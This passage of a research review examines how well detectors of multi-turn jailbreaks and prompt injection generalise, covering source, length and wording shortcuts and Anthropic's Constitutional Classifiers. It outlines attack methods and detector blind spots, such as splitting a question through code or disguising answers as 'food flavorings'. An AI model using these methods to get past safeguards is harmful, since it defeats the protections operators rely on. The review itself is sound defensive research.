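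A probe could produce the same two results by following a crude rule. It could learn to recognise conversations that Qwen3-235B wrote, and give all others the label that is most common among the non-Qwen conversations in training. If LMSYS is left out of training, the only non-Qwen conversations are from SafeDialBench, and all of those are attacks, so the probe flags all of LMSYS. If SafeDialBench is left out, the non-Qwen conversations are from LMSYS and mostly benign, so the probe passes all of SafeDialBench. The test can't show whether the probe follows such a rule. Testing it on harmless conversations by the SafeDialBench annotators would help, because a probe that recognises the source would flag those too.

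When the generated set is left out of training, the detection rate is 18% to 55% and the false positive rate is 12% to 48%. These ranges overlap so much that the probe may do little better than flagging conversations at random. The probe therefore transfers poorly from real and red-team conversations to generated attacks, as it does from generated conversations to real ones.

### How much real data to add

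In a separate experiment, Kulkarni varied the share of real conversations in the training data. The false positive rate fell from 99% with no real conversations to below 1% with 25%, and going beyond 50% made little further difference. A developer who kept all 1,125 generated training conversations would need only 375 real ones to reach a 25% share.

This is encouraging, but a low false positive rate alone doesn't show that a detector is good, since a detector that never flags anything has a rate of 0%. About 79% of the LMSYS training conversations are benign, compared with 21% of the generated ones, so adding LMSYS data also trains the probe to treat conversations of this type as usually safe. The probe could stop flagging them without getting any better at finding the attacks among them.

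The figure of under 1% is also hard to reconcile with the main results. LMSYS conversations make up 46% of the three-source training set, yet the probes flagged 4.9% to 6.9% of the benign LMSYS conversations in the test. The difference may come from SafeDialBench, which adds attacks that no generated conversation resembles, or from a different test set.

For a new deployment, Kulkarni suggests starting with about 1,000 synthetic conversations and adding at least 20 labelled ones from the system's own users. Twenty may be enough to reduce false alarms. But if attacks make up 5% of traffic, a random sample of 20 contains one attack on average, and none about 36% of the time.

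### Leaving out a type of attack

Mishra and colleagues used a narrower version of the test on CRA-Bench, their set of template-based conversations. They left out one family of attacks at a time, together with its benign conversations, and trained CRA-Net on the rest. The scores are AUROCs on the left-out family, using the version of the benchmark with paraphrased templates.

| Family left out | Trained on two other families | Trained on four other families |
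|---|---|---|
| Splitting a request into fragments | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Wearing down the model's refusals | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Collecting facts about a person | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Setting up an unrestricted persona | Not in this version | 0.75 |
| Hiding the request among distractions | Not in this version | 0.64 |
| Mean | 0.38 | 0.63 |

The increase from 0.38 to 0.63 suggests that a greater variety of attacks helps. Part of the increase arises because the mean now includes two new families that are easier than fragmentation and fact collection. For the three families that appear in both columns, the mean rises from 0.38 to 0.59. The larger benchmark also provides twice as many conversations for training and validation, 1,600 instead of 800, so the extra families may not be the only cause of the improvement.

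An AUROC of 0.08 is worse than guessing and means that CRA-Net separated the two groups quite well but ranked them in the wrong order. In the first version of the benchmark, the AUROC for fact collection was 0.00, so every benign conversation scored above every attack. According to Mishra and colleagues, the likely reason is the names in the conversations. The benign conversations are about famous people such as Marie Curie and Alan Turing, while the attacks are about invented people. The software that looks for personal information recognises more names in the benign conversations, which makes them look riskier.

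CRA-Net scored 1.00 on fact collection when its training data included that family. It may have learned that many recognised names in this family mean a conversation is safe, a rule that would be useless against someone collecting facts about a real person. CRA-Bench's balanced, equal-length design removes the simplest shortcuts, but a difference in how the designers chose names created another.

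Refusal wearing transferred well because CRA-Net tracks how often the model refuses, and a falling refusal rate looks much the same on any subject. Mishra and colleagues also tried two training methods meant to make the detector ignore differences between families. With four training families, the methods raised the mean only from 0.63 to 0.64 or 0.65. With two families, one method made no difference and the other reduced the mean to 0.26.

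This tests new attack types but not new sources, because the same templates and paraphrasing model produced every family. Moving to real users would change much more than the attack type.

### When the source gives away the label

Mixing many sources doesn't help if each one contains only attacks or only benign conversations. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* has the largest mixture of multi-turn data discussed here, with 98,626 conversations for training and 14,038 from 24 sources for testing. Its detector encodes each turn separately, then compares the turns. It caught 92.1% of the attacks at a false positive rate of 2.8%, while Claude Opus 4.7, used as a judge, caught 78.3% at 5.8%.

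Each of the 24 sources has only one label. For example, all 2,800 WildChat conversations are safe and all 408 SafeDialBench conversations are attacks. A rule that used only the source would therefore score 100% with no false alarms. Claude was not trained on this mixture, so it could not learn from it which label goes with each source, but the new detector had trained on several of the same sources, including WildChat and ShareGPT.

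The researchers removed test conversations that shared an opening message, a final message or a run of turns with the training data. This prevents the detector from memorising individual conversations, but not from learning what WildChat conversations are like in general. They also generated more than 1,000 benign conversations that resemble attacks in length or structure, so the detector can't treat all generated text as an attack. The low false positive rate suggests that it classifies many of these correctly. But the evaluation gives one score for the whole mixture and leaves out none of the 24 sources, so it can't show how the detector would perform on a new one.

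Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, tested a much simpler detector with a similar weakness in its data. The detector looks for suspicious phrases in each user message and gives the message a score. The score for the conversation is

highest message score + 0.45 × share of messages with a match + bonuses

with a bonus for matching several categories of phrase, for example. The detector blocks any conversation that reaches 0.7. Four messages that each score 0.5 give 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95, whereas an average would have stayed at 0.5 however long the attacker persisted.

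The detector caught 90.8% of 588 attacks and flagged 1.2% of 10,066 benign conversations. Corll assembled all but nine of the attacks from sentences in WildJailbreak, while 10,000 of the benign conversations come from WildChat. Another 60 benign conversations draw on WildJailbreak and contain one suspicious sentence each. A rule that flagged everything from WildJailbreak would beat the detector on both measures, catching 579 attacks (98%) and flagging 60 benign conversations (0.6%).

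The formula can't learn a source's style, because a person wrote the phrase list and training only adjusted a few settings. But Corll selected the attack sentences using the same categories of phrase that the detector looks for. The detector caught nothing on two other collections, one of gradual attacks like Crescendo and one of social engineering. Corll left both out of the main results on the grounds that phrase matching can't detect attacks in innocent language. That is a fair account of the method's limits, but it means the 90.8% applies only to attacks that use recognisable phrases.

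### Leaving out whole datasets of single prompts

The most thorough leave-one-out study, *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), deals with single prompts. Fomin collected 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, including jailbreaks, plainly harmful requests, ordinary questions and instructions hidden in emails or web pages, and trained a linear probe on the internal states of Llama 3.1 8B. Fomin tested the probe with ordinary cross-validation, where the test prompts are new but come from the same datasets as the training prompts, and with a leave-one-dataset-out test, where they come from a dataset left out of training.

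| Model | AUROC, same datasets | AUROC, new dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The four models look equally good and nearly perfect in ordinary cross-validation. On the new datasets, performance drops and differs greatly between models.

Some of the drop may come from differences in calibration between probes. Eleven of the 17 datasets in the test (Fomin merged two of the original 18) have only one label, so AUROC can't be calculated for them individually. Fomin therefore pooled the scores, which meant comparing attacks scored by one probe with benign prompts scored by another. If one probe gives higher scores overall, the pooled AUROC falls even if each probe works well by itself. But accuracy on individual datasets also fell, by as much as 25 points, so calibration between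 probes doesn't explain the whole drop.

Results also varied widely around the average. At a threshold of 0.5, the Llama probe caught 99% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a dataset of instructions hidden in the output of software tools, but only 43% of those in HarmBench. The smallest Qwen model caught none of the InjecAgent attacks. False positive rates ranged from under 1% on a set of general questions to 17% on emails from the Enron company.

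Fomin then tested whether a classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from, using features from Llama's internal states. It was correct 96.6% of the time. If a dataset has only one label, a probe can use this signal as a shortcut, because recognising the dataset is enough to predict the label. But detection accuracy also fell on datasets with both labels. Across five datasets with a reasonable balance of attacks and benign prompts, it was an average of 12.5 points lower when the dataset was left out of training.

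To look for individual shortcuts, Fomin measured how much weight each feature kept when a dataset was missing:

r = smallest value of (weight without dataset i) / (weight with all datasets)

A value near 1 means the feature matters about equally whichever dataset is missing. One feature that fired much more often on attacks kept only 3% of its weight when a single dataset was removed. Of the 50 most important features for Llama, 14 lost at least half their weight this way.

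Removing those 14 features barely changed the result, because other features took their place. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that they caused the drop. Removing the 16 directions in the model's internal states that best identified the dataset didn't help either. Accuracy fell by 1.75 points overall, though it rose by 21 points on one dataset and fell by 34 on another. The signals that identify a dataset seem to overlap with those that identify an attack, so it's hard to remove one and keep the other. None of the seven methods Fomin tried improved accuracy on new datasets by more than 0.7 points.

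The choice of test data can change which detector looks best. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) compared several types of detector on prompts from their training sources and from new sources. Transformer models, which take account of context, did best on the familiar prompts and on the main set of new ones. But a simpler model based on words was surprisingly competitive on a set of deliberately difficult prompts. A developer who tests on only one new source may therefore choose the wrong detector for another source.

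### Recognising that a source is new

All these detectors score inputs from a new source as if the source were familiar. In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) tried to flag inputs that fit none of the known sources. They used eleven attack methods, including automated searches and human-written prompts, against four models. In each of 330 configurations, they treated one method as unknown and the others as known.

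For each new prompt x and each known source k, the method measures how far the prompt's internal representation is from the centre of that source. It then compares this distance with those of n stored prompts from the source:

p(x, k) = (1 + number of stored prompts at least as far away) / (n + 1)

If 4 of the 99 stored prompts are at least as far away, p is 5/100 = 0.05, so the new prompt would be unusual for that source. For each source, the researchers average −log p, the evidence against that source, over the last ten prompts. They then take the lowest average, which belongs to the known source that fits best. The alarm sounds if this lowest average stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row.

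This version detected 45.8% of the unknown sources. Another version, which accumulates evidence from the entire stream of prompts, detected 64.8%. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 streams from a single known source. When a stream switched from one known source to another, they raised false alarms less than 1% of the time.

The closer an unknown source was to the nearest known one, the less often the method detected it (distance and detection rate had a correlation of 0.98 across the eleven methods). Missing a nearby source might not matter much if a detector trained on the known source also works on the unknown one, but Qian and colleagues did not test that.

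Prompt Guard 2, an existing filter, alone blocked 30.4% of the attacks that had originally succeeded. Sending every prompt after an alarm to a stricter review raised that share to 37.4% with the ten-prompt version of the alarm and 40.0% with the other version.

These streams contain only attack prompts, often hundreds in a row from the same source. A public chatbot receives mostly harmless messages, and the attacks among them come from many people at once. In that setting, the method might respond to a new kind of harmless user, or average a few unusual attacks with ordinary traffic and miss them. It also examines single prompts, so it would need changes to track an attack across a conversation.

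### What a sound mixing test needs

Every source needs both attacks and benign conversations, collected in the same way. For SafeDialBench, this would mean asking the same annotators to hold harmless conversations on the same subjects with the same models. For LMSYS-Chat-1M, it would mean having people read both flagged and unflagged conversations, so that a politely worded attack isn't counted as benign. Even then, the famous names in CRA-Bench are a reason to check for accidental differences between the attacks and the benign conversations. One check is to train a simple classifier on features that should be irrelevant, such as names or message length, and see whether it can predict the label.

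Developers should report the detection rate and the false positive rate for each source, using the same threshold for all of them. They should also give the number of conversations, because rates from small sets are imprecise. For example, Qwen's false positive rate of 2.0% on generated conversations is 4 out of 200, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8% to 5%. A developer would need thousands of benign conversations from each source to compare two detectors that both flag around 1% of them.

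Developers should hold out at least one source entirely, using it neither to train the detector nor to choose the threshold, layer or features. Kulkarni's final probe was trained on all three of its sources, so none was held out. WildChat would be a natural candidate, but real multi-turn attacks are scarce there. At the rate Mishra and colleagues found them, collecting 200 for a test would require searching about 680,000 conversations. People would also have to read a sample of the conversations that the moderation tool passed, to find attacks in inoffensive language.

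## Controlled tests of position, length and wording as misleading cues

Researchers have to vary position, length and wording one at a time to find out whether each one makes detectors fail on real conversations. They have done this reasonably well for length and wording, but the tests of position are indirect and rely mostly on generated conversations.

### Removing the turn number

An early version of Kulkarni's probe received the turn number as an extra feature. Removing it raised the detection rate by 1.2 percentage points, which Kulkarni attributes to the loss of a misleading length cue. A version of the probe that used features extracted from Gemma's internal states relied more on the turn number (4.6% importance) than on any content feature (at most 0.75%).

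Deleting the turn number doesn't hide the position, however. The remaining features include cumulative drift, C(t), and mean drift. Dividing one by the other gives

C(t) ÷ [C(t) / (t − 1)] = t − 1

If cumulative drift is 35 and mean drift is 5, the user must be on message 8. Decision trees don't divide one feature by another, but they can approximate the result with a series of cut-offs on the two features. The 1.2 points therefore measure only the effect of removing the turn number. Removing all information about position could have a larger effect.

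### Why drift has little time to build in an early attack

Suppose each harmless message moves the model's internal state by 5 units and the first harmful one moves it by 20. The table shows the probe's drift features when the attack starts.

| Attack starts at message | Drift | Cumulative drift | Mean drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 6 | 20 | 40 | 8 |
| 10 | 20 | 60 | 6.7 |

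A probe trained on late attacks can learn to treat high cumulative drift as a sign of an attack. An attack at message 2 has a cumulative drift of only 20, which a harmless conversation reaches by message 5. The early attack's mean drift is unusually high, so the probe could still catch it. If the attack is in the first message, the drift features hold only their default values, and the probe can use only the internal state.

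Kulkarni tested how much drift the probe needs by altering the recorded states, moving each adversarial turn's state part of the way back to the previous one:

v′(t) = (1 − α) · v(t) + α · v(t − 1)

With α = 0.3, which removes 30% of the movement, the probes still caught 88% to 89% of attacks. Detection fell below half only when α reached 0.8 to 0.9, so a somewhat weaker signal at the harmful turn is unlikely to explain a large drop in detection. But this version of the test kept the lead-up and the drift that had built up during it, and an attack that starts early has no lead-up.

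A more direct check would need no new data. Kulkarni could group the 166 LMSYS attacks in the test set by the position of the first flagged message and compare detection rates across the groups. If timing is the problem, the probe should miss early attacks more often than late ones.

### Longer steering phases

Kulkarni's test of longer steering phases comes closest to changing the timing on purpose. When the average number of pivoting turns rose from 1.9 to 6.7, the probes flagged 66–83% of attacks before the first adversarial turn, up from 22–26%. The average lead time rose from 0.1–0.3 turns to 1.3–1.6 turns.

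Part of this increase would happen even if the probe learned nothing from the extra turns, because each one is another chance for an alarm. If every pivoting turn has the same independent chance of triggering one, and q is the original early detection rate, the expected rate for the longer attacks is

1 − (1 − q)^(6.7 / 1.9)

| Model | Original attacks | Expected from extra chances alone | Longer attacks |
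|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 23% | 60% | 66% |
| Mistral | 26% | 65% | 77% |
| Qwen | 26% | 65% | 80% |
| Llama | 22% | 58% | 83% |

For Gemma, extra chances at detection account for nearly all of the increase. For Llama, they leave 25 points of the increase unexplained, so the signal may also get stronger as the steering continues. The original attacks give some support for this. Early detection was 10% for attacks with one pivoting turn and over 60% for those with three or more, whereas three independent chances of 10% would give only 27%.

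The experiment has no benign conversations of the same length as the attacks, so it can't show how many of the early alarms occurred because the probe had more turns to score. The longer attacks also differ in wording, because the prompt asked for questions that were "individually deniable".

Early detection also varied by type of attack. On the original attacks, the Llama probe gave early warning in 44% of gradual escalations but only 15% of tool-use attacks, whose individual requests look like ordinary use. Trust-building attacks had the fewest pivoting turns, but the probe caught 26% of them early, a higher rate than for three of the other types, so the length of the steering phase is not the only influence.

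### Why conversation-level labels depend on timing

Many datasets mark a whole conversation as an attack without saying where the attack begins. Kulkarni compared labels of this kind with turn-level labels on generated data:

| Training labels | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, pivoting or adversarial for each turn | 96–98% | 0.5–2% |
| Attack or benign for the whole conversation | 100% | 50–59% |

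The probe scores individual turns, so a conversation-level label has to apply to every turn. When the attack starts 81% of the way through, the attack label also covers the roughly 80% of turns that come before the user asks for anything harmful. In a 12-message conversation where the attack starts at message 10, nine of the 12 labels are wrong.

These errors are especially damaging because the same ordinary question, such as one about cloud security, can appear in both attacks and benign conversations, with opposite labels. Attacks make up 885 of the 1,125 generated training conversations, so a question that could come from either group has the attack label about 79% of the time. A probe that learned this proportion would score the question above 0.5 and flag it, although the class weight in Kulkarni's training setup may bring such scores closer to 0.5. One flagged turn is enough to flag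 the whole conversation.

With an onset of 26%, only about a quarter of the turns come before the attack, so copying the label would cause far fewer errors if everything after the onset belongs to the attack. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, however, the flagged messages are scattered, and by the rough estimate given earlier they make up only a quarter of the turns in an attack conversation. If the label means "this message is harmful", copying it would still mislabel about three quarters of the turns.

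Kulkarni concludes that three-phase labels are essential, but the comparison changes both whether each turn has its own label and whether there is a pivoting category. Training a probe on generated data with each turn labeled only "benign" or "adversarial" would separate their effects. The LMSYS data already have such labels, and the mixed-source probes flagged only 5% to 7% of benign LMSYS conversations, so the pivoting label may matter less than having a label for every turn.

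### When length nearly reveals the outcome

*PSYCHOPASS* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026) provides the clearest demonstration of a length shortcut. The researchers ran 7,525 automated Crescendo attacks against four models. A small Llama model wrote the attacks, and a larger model judged whether they had succeeded. Each run stopped when the attack succeeded or after eight turns, and 69.6% succeeded. The task was to predict success from the path of the conversation. The results show how length can mislead a classifier, but not how well a classifier can tell attacks from ordinary chats, because all the conversations are attacks.

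Ozmen and Majumdar turned each message into a vector and measured the path from one message to the next, including its total length, directness and tendency to double back. Path length closely resembles Kulkarni's cumulative drift, but it is computed from the text instead of the model's internal states.

Simple classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.991 with these features because failed attacks always last eight turns, while successful ones last 3.3 on average. A rule that predicts success for any conversation shorter than eight turns would be nearly perfect. Removing the number of turns did not change the AUROC, because path length grows with every message and substituted for it as a measure of length. Cumulative drift grows in the same way, which is another reason to doubt that Kulkarni removed the length cue by deleting the turn number.

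Ozmen and Majumdar then kept only conversations with at least six turns and cut each one to its first six. Finally, they removed more turns from the end to see how early the remaining signal appeared. The last column gives results for Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier for harmful content.

| Turns included | Conversations | AUROC, path features | AUROC, Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7,525 | 0.991 | Not tested |
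| First 6 | 2,926 | 0.65–0.70 | 0.58 |
| First 5 | 2,926 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| First 4 | 2,926 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| First 3 | 2,926 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| First 2 | 2,926 | 0.61 | 0.49 |

The range for six turns covers two ways of making the vectors and two classifiers, and the rows below it use the best combination. A weak signal remains after controlling for length. With six turns, only 29% to 32% of the attacks predicted to succeed did so, compared with 22% of all attacks in the set.

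The control also changed which attacks were tested. The 2,926 conversations include essentially all the failures but only about 640 of the 5,240 successes, because most successful attacks ended before turn six, so the results describe slow successes. Attacks that succeeded exactly at turn six also keep their final, harmful reply, which failed attacks lack. The two-turn result avoids this problem, so its AUROC of 0.61 is the best evidence that something about the opening predicts success.

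Even that signal may come from the target model rather than the attacker. Success rates ranged from 48% against gpt-oss-120b to 81% against Qwen 2.5 7B, and the features include the path of the target's replies, so a classifier could do better than chance just by recognising the target model.

Ozmen and Majumdar estimate that length accounts for about 95% of the original classifier's ability to separate successes from failures. They convert each AUROC into a distance between two bell curves:

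d′ = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. An AUROC of 0.991 gives a d′ of 3.35, and 0.70 gives 0.74. The squared ratio, (0.74 / 3.35)², is about 5%, which leaves 95% for length. This is rough because the failed attacks are all exactly eight turns long, so their lengths aren't normally distributed, and because the two AUROCs come from different sets of conversations.

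Conversation length also predicts the label in other datasets. Mishra and colleagues point out that every gradual attack in CoSafe has three user turns and every other conversation has one, so counting turns gives a perfect AUROC of 1.0. Ozmen and Majumdar recommend reporting results both with and without a control for length and using the difference to measure how much length affects them.

### How false alarms add up in long conversations

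Length can also cause false alarms without misleading the detector, simply because there are more turns to score. If a detector wrongly flags a benign turn with probability p, and errors on different turns are independent, the chance that it flags a benign conversation of n turns is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a detector flags a conversation if it flags any turn in it, and it has a 2% chance of flagging each benign turn, independently of the others. It would then wrongly flag 15% of benign conversations with eight turns, 33% of those with 20 and 64% of those with 50. To keep the false positive rate at 5% for 20-turn conversations, the detector could flag only about 0.26% of benign turns.

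Real errors aren't independent. Kulkarni's mixed test set has 14,728 user turns in 1,797 conversations, an average of 8.2. The table compares the formula's predictions for 8.2 turns with the false positive rates Kulkarni measured.

| Detector | Benign turns flagged | Benign conversations flagged, predicted | Benign conversations flagged, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 3.5% | 25% | 16.1% |
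| LLM Guard | 6.8% | 44% | 27.9% |
| Lakera Guard | 32.7% | 96% | 76.3% |
| Kulkarni's probe on Qwen | 2.0% | 15% | 2.4% |

The measured rates are lower because errors cluster in certain conversations. A conversation about computer security may trigger a detector several times, while one about cooking never does. For Kulkarni's probe, many of the wrongly flagged turns may also be harmless openings of attack conversations, which count as per-turn errors but not as false alarms on benign conversations.

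The LMSYS results by length go against the formula altogether:

| Turns in conversation | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 53–58% | 4.6–5.7% |
| 11–20 | 55–66% | 3.9–6.1% |
| 21 or more | 31–42% | 0–2.9% |

If false alarms simply added up, the last row would have the highest false positive rate. Besides the earlier explanations, truncation could be why it doesn't. Kulkarni lists a 4,096-token input limit as one of the controls for length, and a conversation with more than 20 turns could easily exceed it. If the software cuts off the end of the text, the probe doesn't receive the later messages, which would reduce both detections and false alarms. This explanation fails if the software cuts off the beginning instead.

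Small errors adding up across turns also cannot explain why the probe trained only on generated data flagged 99.1% of benign LMSYS conversations. To reach that rate in ten-turn conversations with independent errors, the probe would have to flag about 38% of individual turns, and even more if the errors clustered. It must therefore have been wrong about a large share of ordinary messages.

### Paraphrased templates and unfamiliar prompts

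Mishra and colleagues tested wording while holding length and onset fixed. The first version of CRA-Bench uses 75 fixed sentence templates. For the second, GPT-4o mini wrote eight paraphrases of each template, bringing the total to 675. The most common user message appeared 200 times in the first version and 36 times in the second. The number of turns, the entities, the topics and the meaning of the labels stayed the same.

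| Detector | AUROC, fixed templates | AUROC, paraphrased | False positive rate, fixed | False positive rate, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRA-Net | 0.993 | 0.829 | 0.8% | 42.5% |
| CRA-Net without its length penalty | 0.881 | 0.931 | 45.0% | 24.2% |
| CRA-Net DA | 0.919 | 0.919 | 29.2% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o mini as a judge | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0% | 0% |

(Mishra and colleagues set each threshold to catch 90% of attacks in validation data.)

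CRA-Net's drop of 0.164 suggests that much of its original score came from recognising repeated sentences. CRA-Net DA had the same overall AUROC on both versions, but its AUROC on fragmented requests rose from 0.53 to 0.74, while its scores on the other two families fell slightly. The variant without the length penalty improved. Paraphrasing does not easily explain this gain, which may reflect chance variation between training runs.

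The researchers retrained each detector on the paraphrased data, so the test measures how much harder the task becomes when sentences repeat less often. It doesn't measure how a detector trained on the fixed templates would handle new wording. The paraphrased training and test sets also draw on the same 675 templates and still contain the famous names that distort one of the attack families. A real user's wording would differ from the training data much more than the paraphrased test set does.

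In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) tested how unfamiliar wording affects detection on single prompts. Their detector, HERALD, measures how strongly a prompt's internal representation points in a "harmful" direction at each layer of the model, then classifies the pattern across layers. They trained it on WildGuardMix and tested it on WildJailbreak. Both datasets draw on WildChat, so a high score could partly reflect familiar phrasing.

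To check, Mohammad and Bayazıt selected 412 WildJailbreak prompts that shared few two-word sequences with the training data and used attack strategies absent from it. The scores are F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Detector | All of WildJailbreak | Low-overlap prompts | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| HERALD on OLMo2 7B | 98.4 | 95.7 | 2.7 |
| HERALD on Llama 3.1 8B | 95.8 | 93.1 | 2.7 |
| Simple embedding classifier on OLMo2 7B | 94.2 | 90.1 | 4.1 |
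| ShieldGemma 2 | 96.9 | 94.2 | 2.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 96.4 | 94.8 | 1.6 |

ShieldGemma and Llama Guard also did worse, although Mohammad and Bayazıt say they have no overlap with WildGuardMix. The selected prompts may therefore be harder, and familiar wording may explain at most about one point of HERALD's drop. Changing the training dataset had a much larger effect. When Mohammad and Bayazıt trained HERALD on Aegis instead of WildGuardMix, its F1 on HarmBench fell from 97.6 to 84.9 on Llama.

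The modest drop is reassuring about word-for-word overlap, but language models also wrote the low-overlap prompts, so those prompts can share a tone or sentence structure with the training data even when they have few word sequences in common.

### Probes that learn surface patterns

A probe can also react to a request's wording instead of its content. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested this with probes trained to separate malicious prompts from ordinary ones. When the ordinary prompts came from Dolly, a collection of everyday instructions, accuracy was 99% to 100% on four sets of malicious prompts. On "cleaned" versions of the same sets, made to control for surface patterns, accuracy fell to between 18% and 37%. The study traces the failure to the probes' reliance on the format and phrasing typical of instructions and on words common in malicious requests.

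The drops of 63 to 81 points are far larger than those for HERALD or CRA-Net, but the tests make different changes. Paraphrasing varies an attack's words and keeps its purpose, while cleaning is meant to break the link between surface patterns and the label. A probe that depends on phrases like "explain how to" could do well on the paraphrasing test and badly on the cleaning test.

*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) examines related shortcuts in defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model processes. In one test, the researchers added words common in attacks to harmless prompts, and some models and filters rejected many more of them as a result. A detector could make the same kind of mistake when a real user asks how to "ignore" an error message or "override" a setting.

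One possible remedy is to add a short classification instruction to the end of each input before recording the model's internal state for the probe. In *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026), this consistently improved the detection of malicious prompts. An instruction with no meaningful criterion was enough to improve the ranking, and naming the real criterion also helped at low false positive rates. The researchers don't know why the format helps, but a fixed ending may make the final state depend less on how the user's message ends. They only conjecture that the method extends to multi-turn conversations, and instructions tailored to one benchmark did worse on other kinds of text.

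### The missing experiment on timing

None of these studies moves the onset of an attack while keeping its wording, topic and length the same, and then tests the resulting detectors on user logs. Three existing tests come close:

- Mohammad and Bayazıt added harmless text to the end of jailbreak prompts, which moves the harmful part away from the end but also makes the prompt longer. HERALD's F1 on Llama fell from 86.3 to 85.0 with 50 extra tokens and to 81.5 with 200.
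- *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* measured how a model's responses varied with the position of a question among five harmless ones. This isolates position, but within a single prompt and without an attack.
- CRA-Bench's template for fragmented requests allows four, six or eight fragments. In an eight-turn conversation, the first would come at turn 5, 3 or 1. The onset changes, but so does the number of harmful turns.

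A suitable experiment could combine a harmful request that makes sense on its own with nine harmless exchanges on the same topic. The researchers would place the request second, fifth or ninth in otherwise identical ten-exchange conversations. They would also make a benign copy of each conversation, with a harmless question in place of the request. They would train one detector on early attacks, one on late attacks and one on a mixture, using the same number of conversations and the same turn-level labels.

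The model's replies are the hardest part to control. If the model refuses the request in the second exchange, its later replies may be more cautious, so moving the request also changes the text that follows. Researchers could use fixed replies, which would keep the wording constant but make some conversations less natural, or generate new replies and measure how much they differ. Gradual attacks like Crescendo are even harder to test this way, because the harmful request depends on the earlier exchanges.

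The researchers would then run all three detectors on the same user logs, in which people had marked the first adversarial turn. To compare the detectors fairly, they would set each detector's threshold to give the same false positive rate on a separate sample of benign logs. If the detector trained on early attacks caught more of the early attacks in the logs, timing would be a cause of the gap. If all three missed the same attacks, the more likely causes would be wording, subject matter or the assistant's replies. With the 166 attacks in Kulkarni's test set, a detection rate near 50% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so the logs would need to contain several hundred attacks.

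## Evidence from deployed systems and from user logs over time

Anthropic trains the jailbreak detectors for its Claude models mainly on synthetic data, and the latest ones refuse fewer than one in a thousand requests from real users. This is the best evidence against the general claim that synthetic training fails. But Anthropic used real conversations to set the thresholds, and the detectors cover a narrow range of subjects.

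### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the first two versions. The developer writes a "constitution", which lists permitted content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and restricted content, such as how to acquire restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then writes requests and replies of both kinds. Further steps translate and paraphrase them, apply known jailbreak techniques and generate new attacks, some of them multi-turn. One classifier reads the user's prompt, and another reads the reply as the model writes it.

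The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, because Sharma and colleagues had prioritized stopping attacks over avoiding false alarms. The second version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points (19 extra refusals) in a random sample of 5,000 conversations. Sharma and colleagues had expanded the list of permitted content, varied the training examples more and reset the thresholds, so no single change explains the improvement. When they applied the same methods to biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well, the false positive rate was about 1.74%.

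Sharma and colleagues used real conversations from WildChat to help set the new thresholds. They looked for the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while adding no more than 0.5 points to the refusal rate on multi-turn conversations. They allowed up to 5% on single-turn ones.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared four later systems. They used WildChat again, aiming for a refusal rate of 0.1%.

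| System | Production traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 red-team queries | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 0.073% | 0.0187 | 100% |
| One classifier for prompt and reply together | 0.038% | 0.0089 | 150% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 0.036% | 0.0088 | 28% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 0.050% | 0.0051 | 3.5% |

All four refused production traffic at a rate below the 0.1% target. A threshold set on one group of real users therefore worked well on another, whereas the threshold that Sheta and Masoudi set with generated chats failed on WildChat.

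Cunningham and colleagues compare the last system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 2025 rate of 0.38%. But their rebuilt version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so most of the reduction did not come from the new architecture.

The probe in the last system also bears on the question of labels. Its training labels cover a whole exchange between user and model, and Kulkarni had found that labels for whole conversations caused mass false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues deal with this by weighting the training error at each token t by

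w(t) = exp(z(t)/τ) / Σ exp(z(s)/τ)

Here z(t) is the probe's score averaged over the last 16 tokens, the sum runs over all positions s, and τ is set to 1. Suppose a harmful exchange has two positions, a harmless one that scores −3 and a harmful one that scores 3. Their weights are about 0.002 and 0.998, so the low score on the harmless position adds almost nothing to the probe's loss. Turn-level labels may therefore be less essential than Kulkarni concludes.

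### What the red-teamers found

An estimated 183 active red-teamers spent more than 3,000 hours on the 2025 prototype, trying to get answers to ten questions about weapons. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten with even half the detail an unprotected model gives.

Later testing revealed two weaknesses in this design. Attackers could scatter pieces of a forbidden question through a computer program and have the model reassemble it. They could also have the model disguise its answer, for example by calling chemicals "food flavorings", so that the reply looked innocent by itself. Such attacks can make the model's answers less accurate. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% under one attack and to 49% under another.

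Cunningham and colleagues reduced these weaknesses without new training data by running their prompt classifier on the prompt and reply together. This roughly halved the rate of serious vulnerabilities. A detector with adequate training data can therefore still miss an attack if it reads only the prompt.

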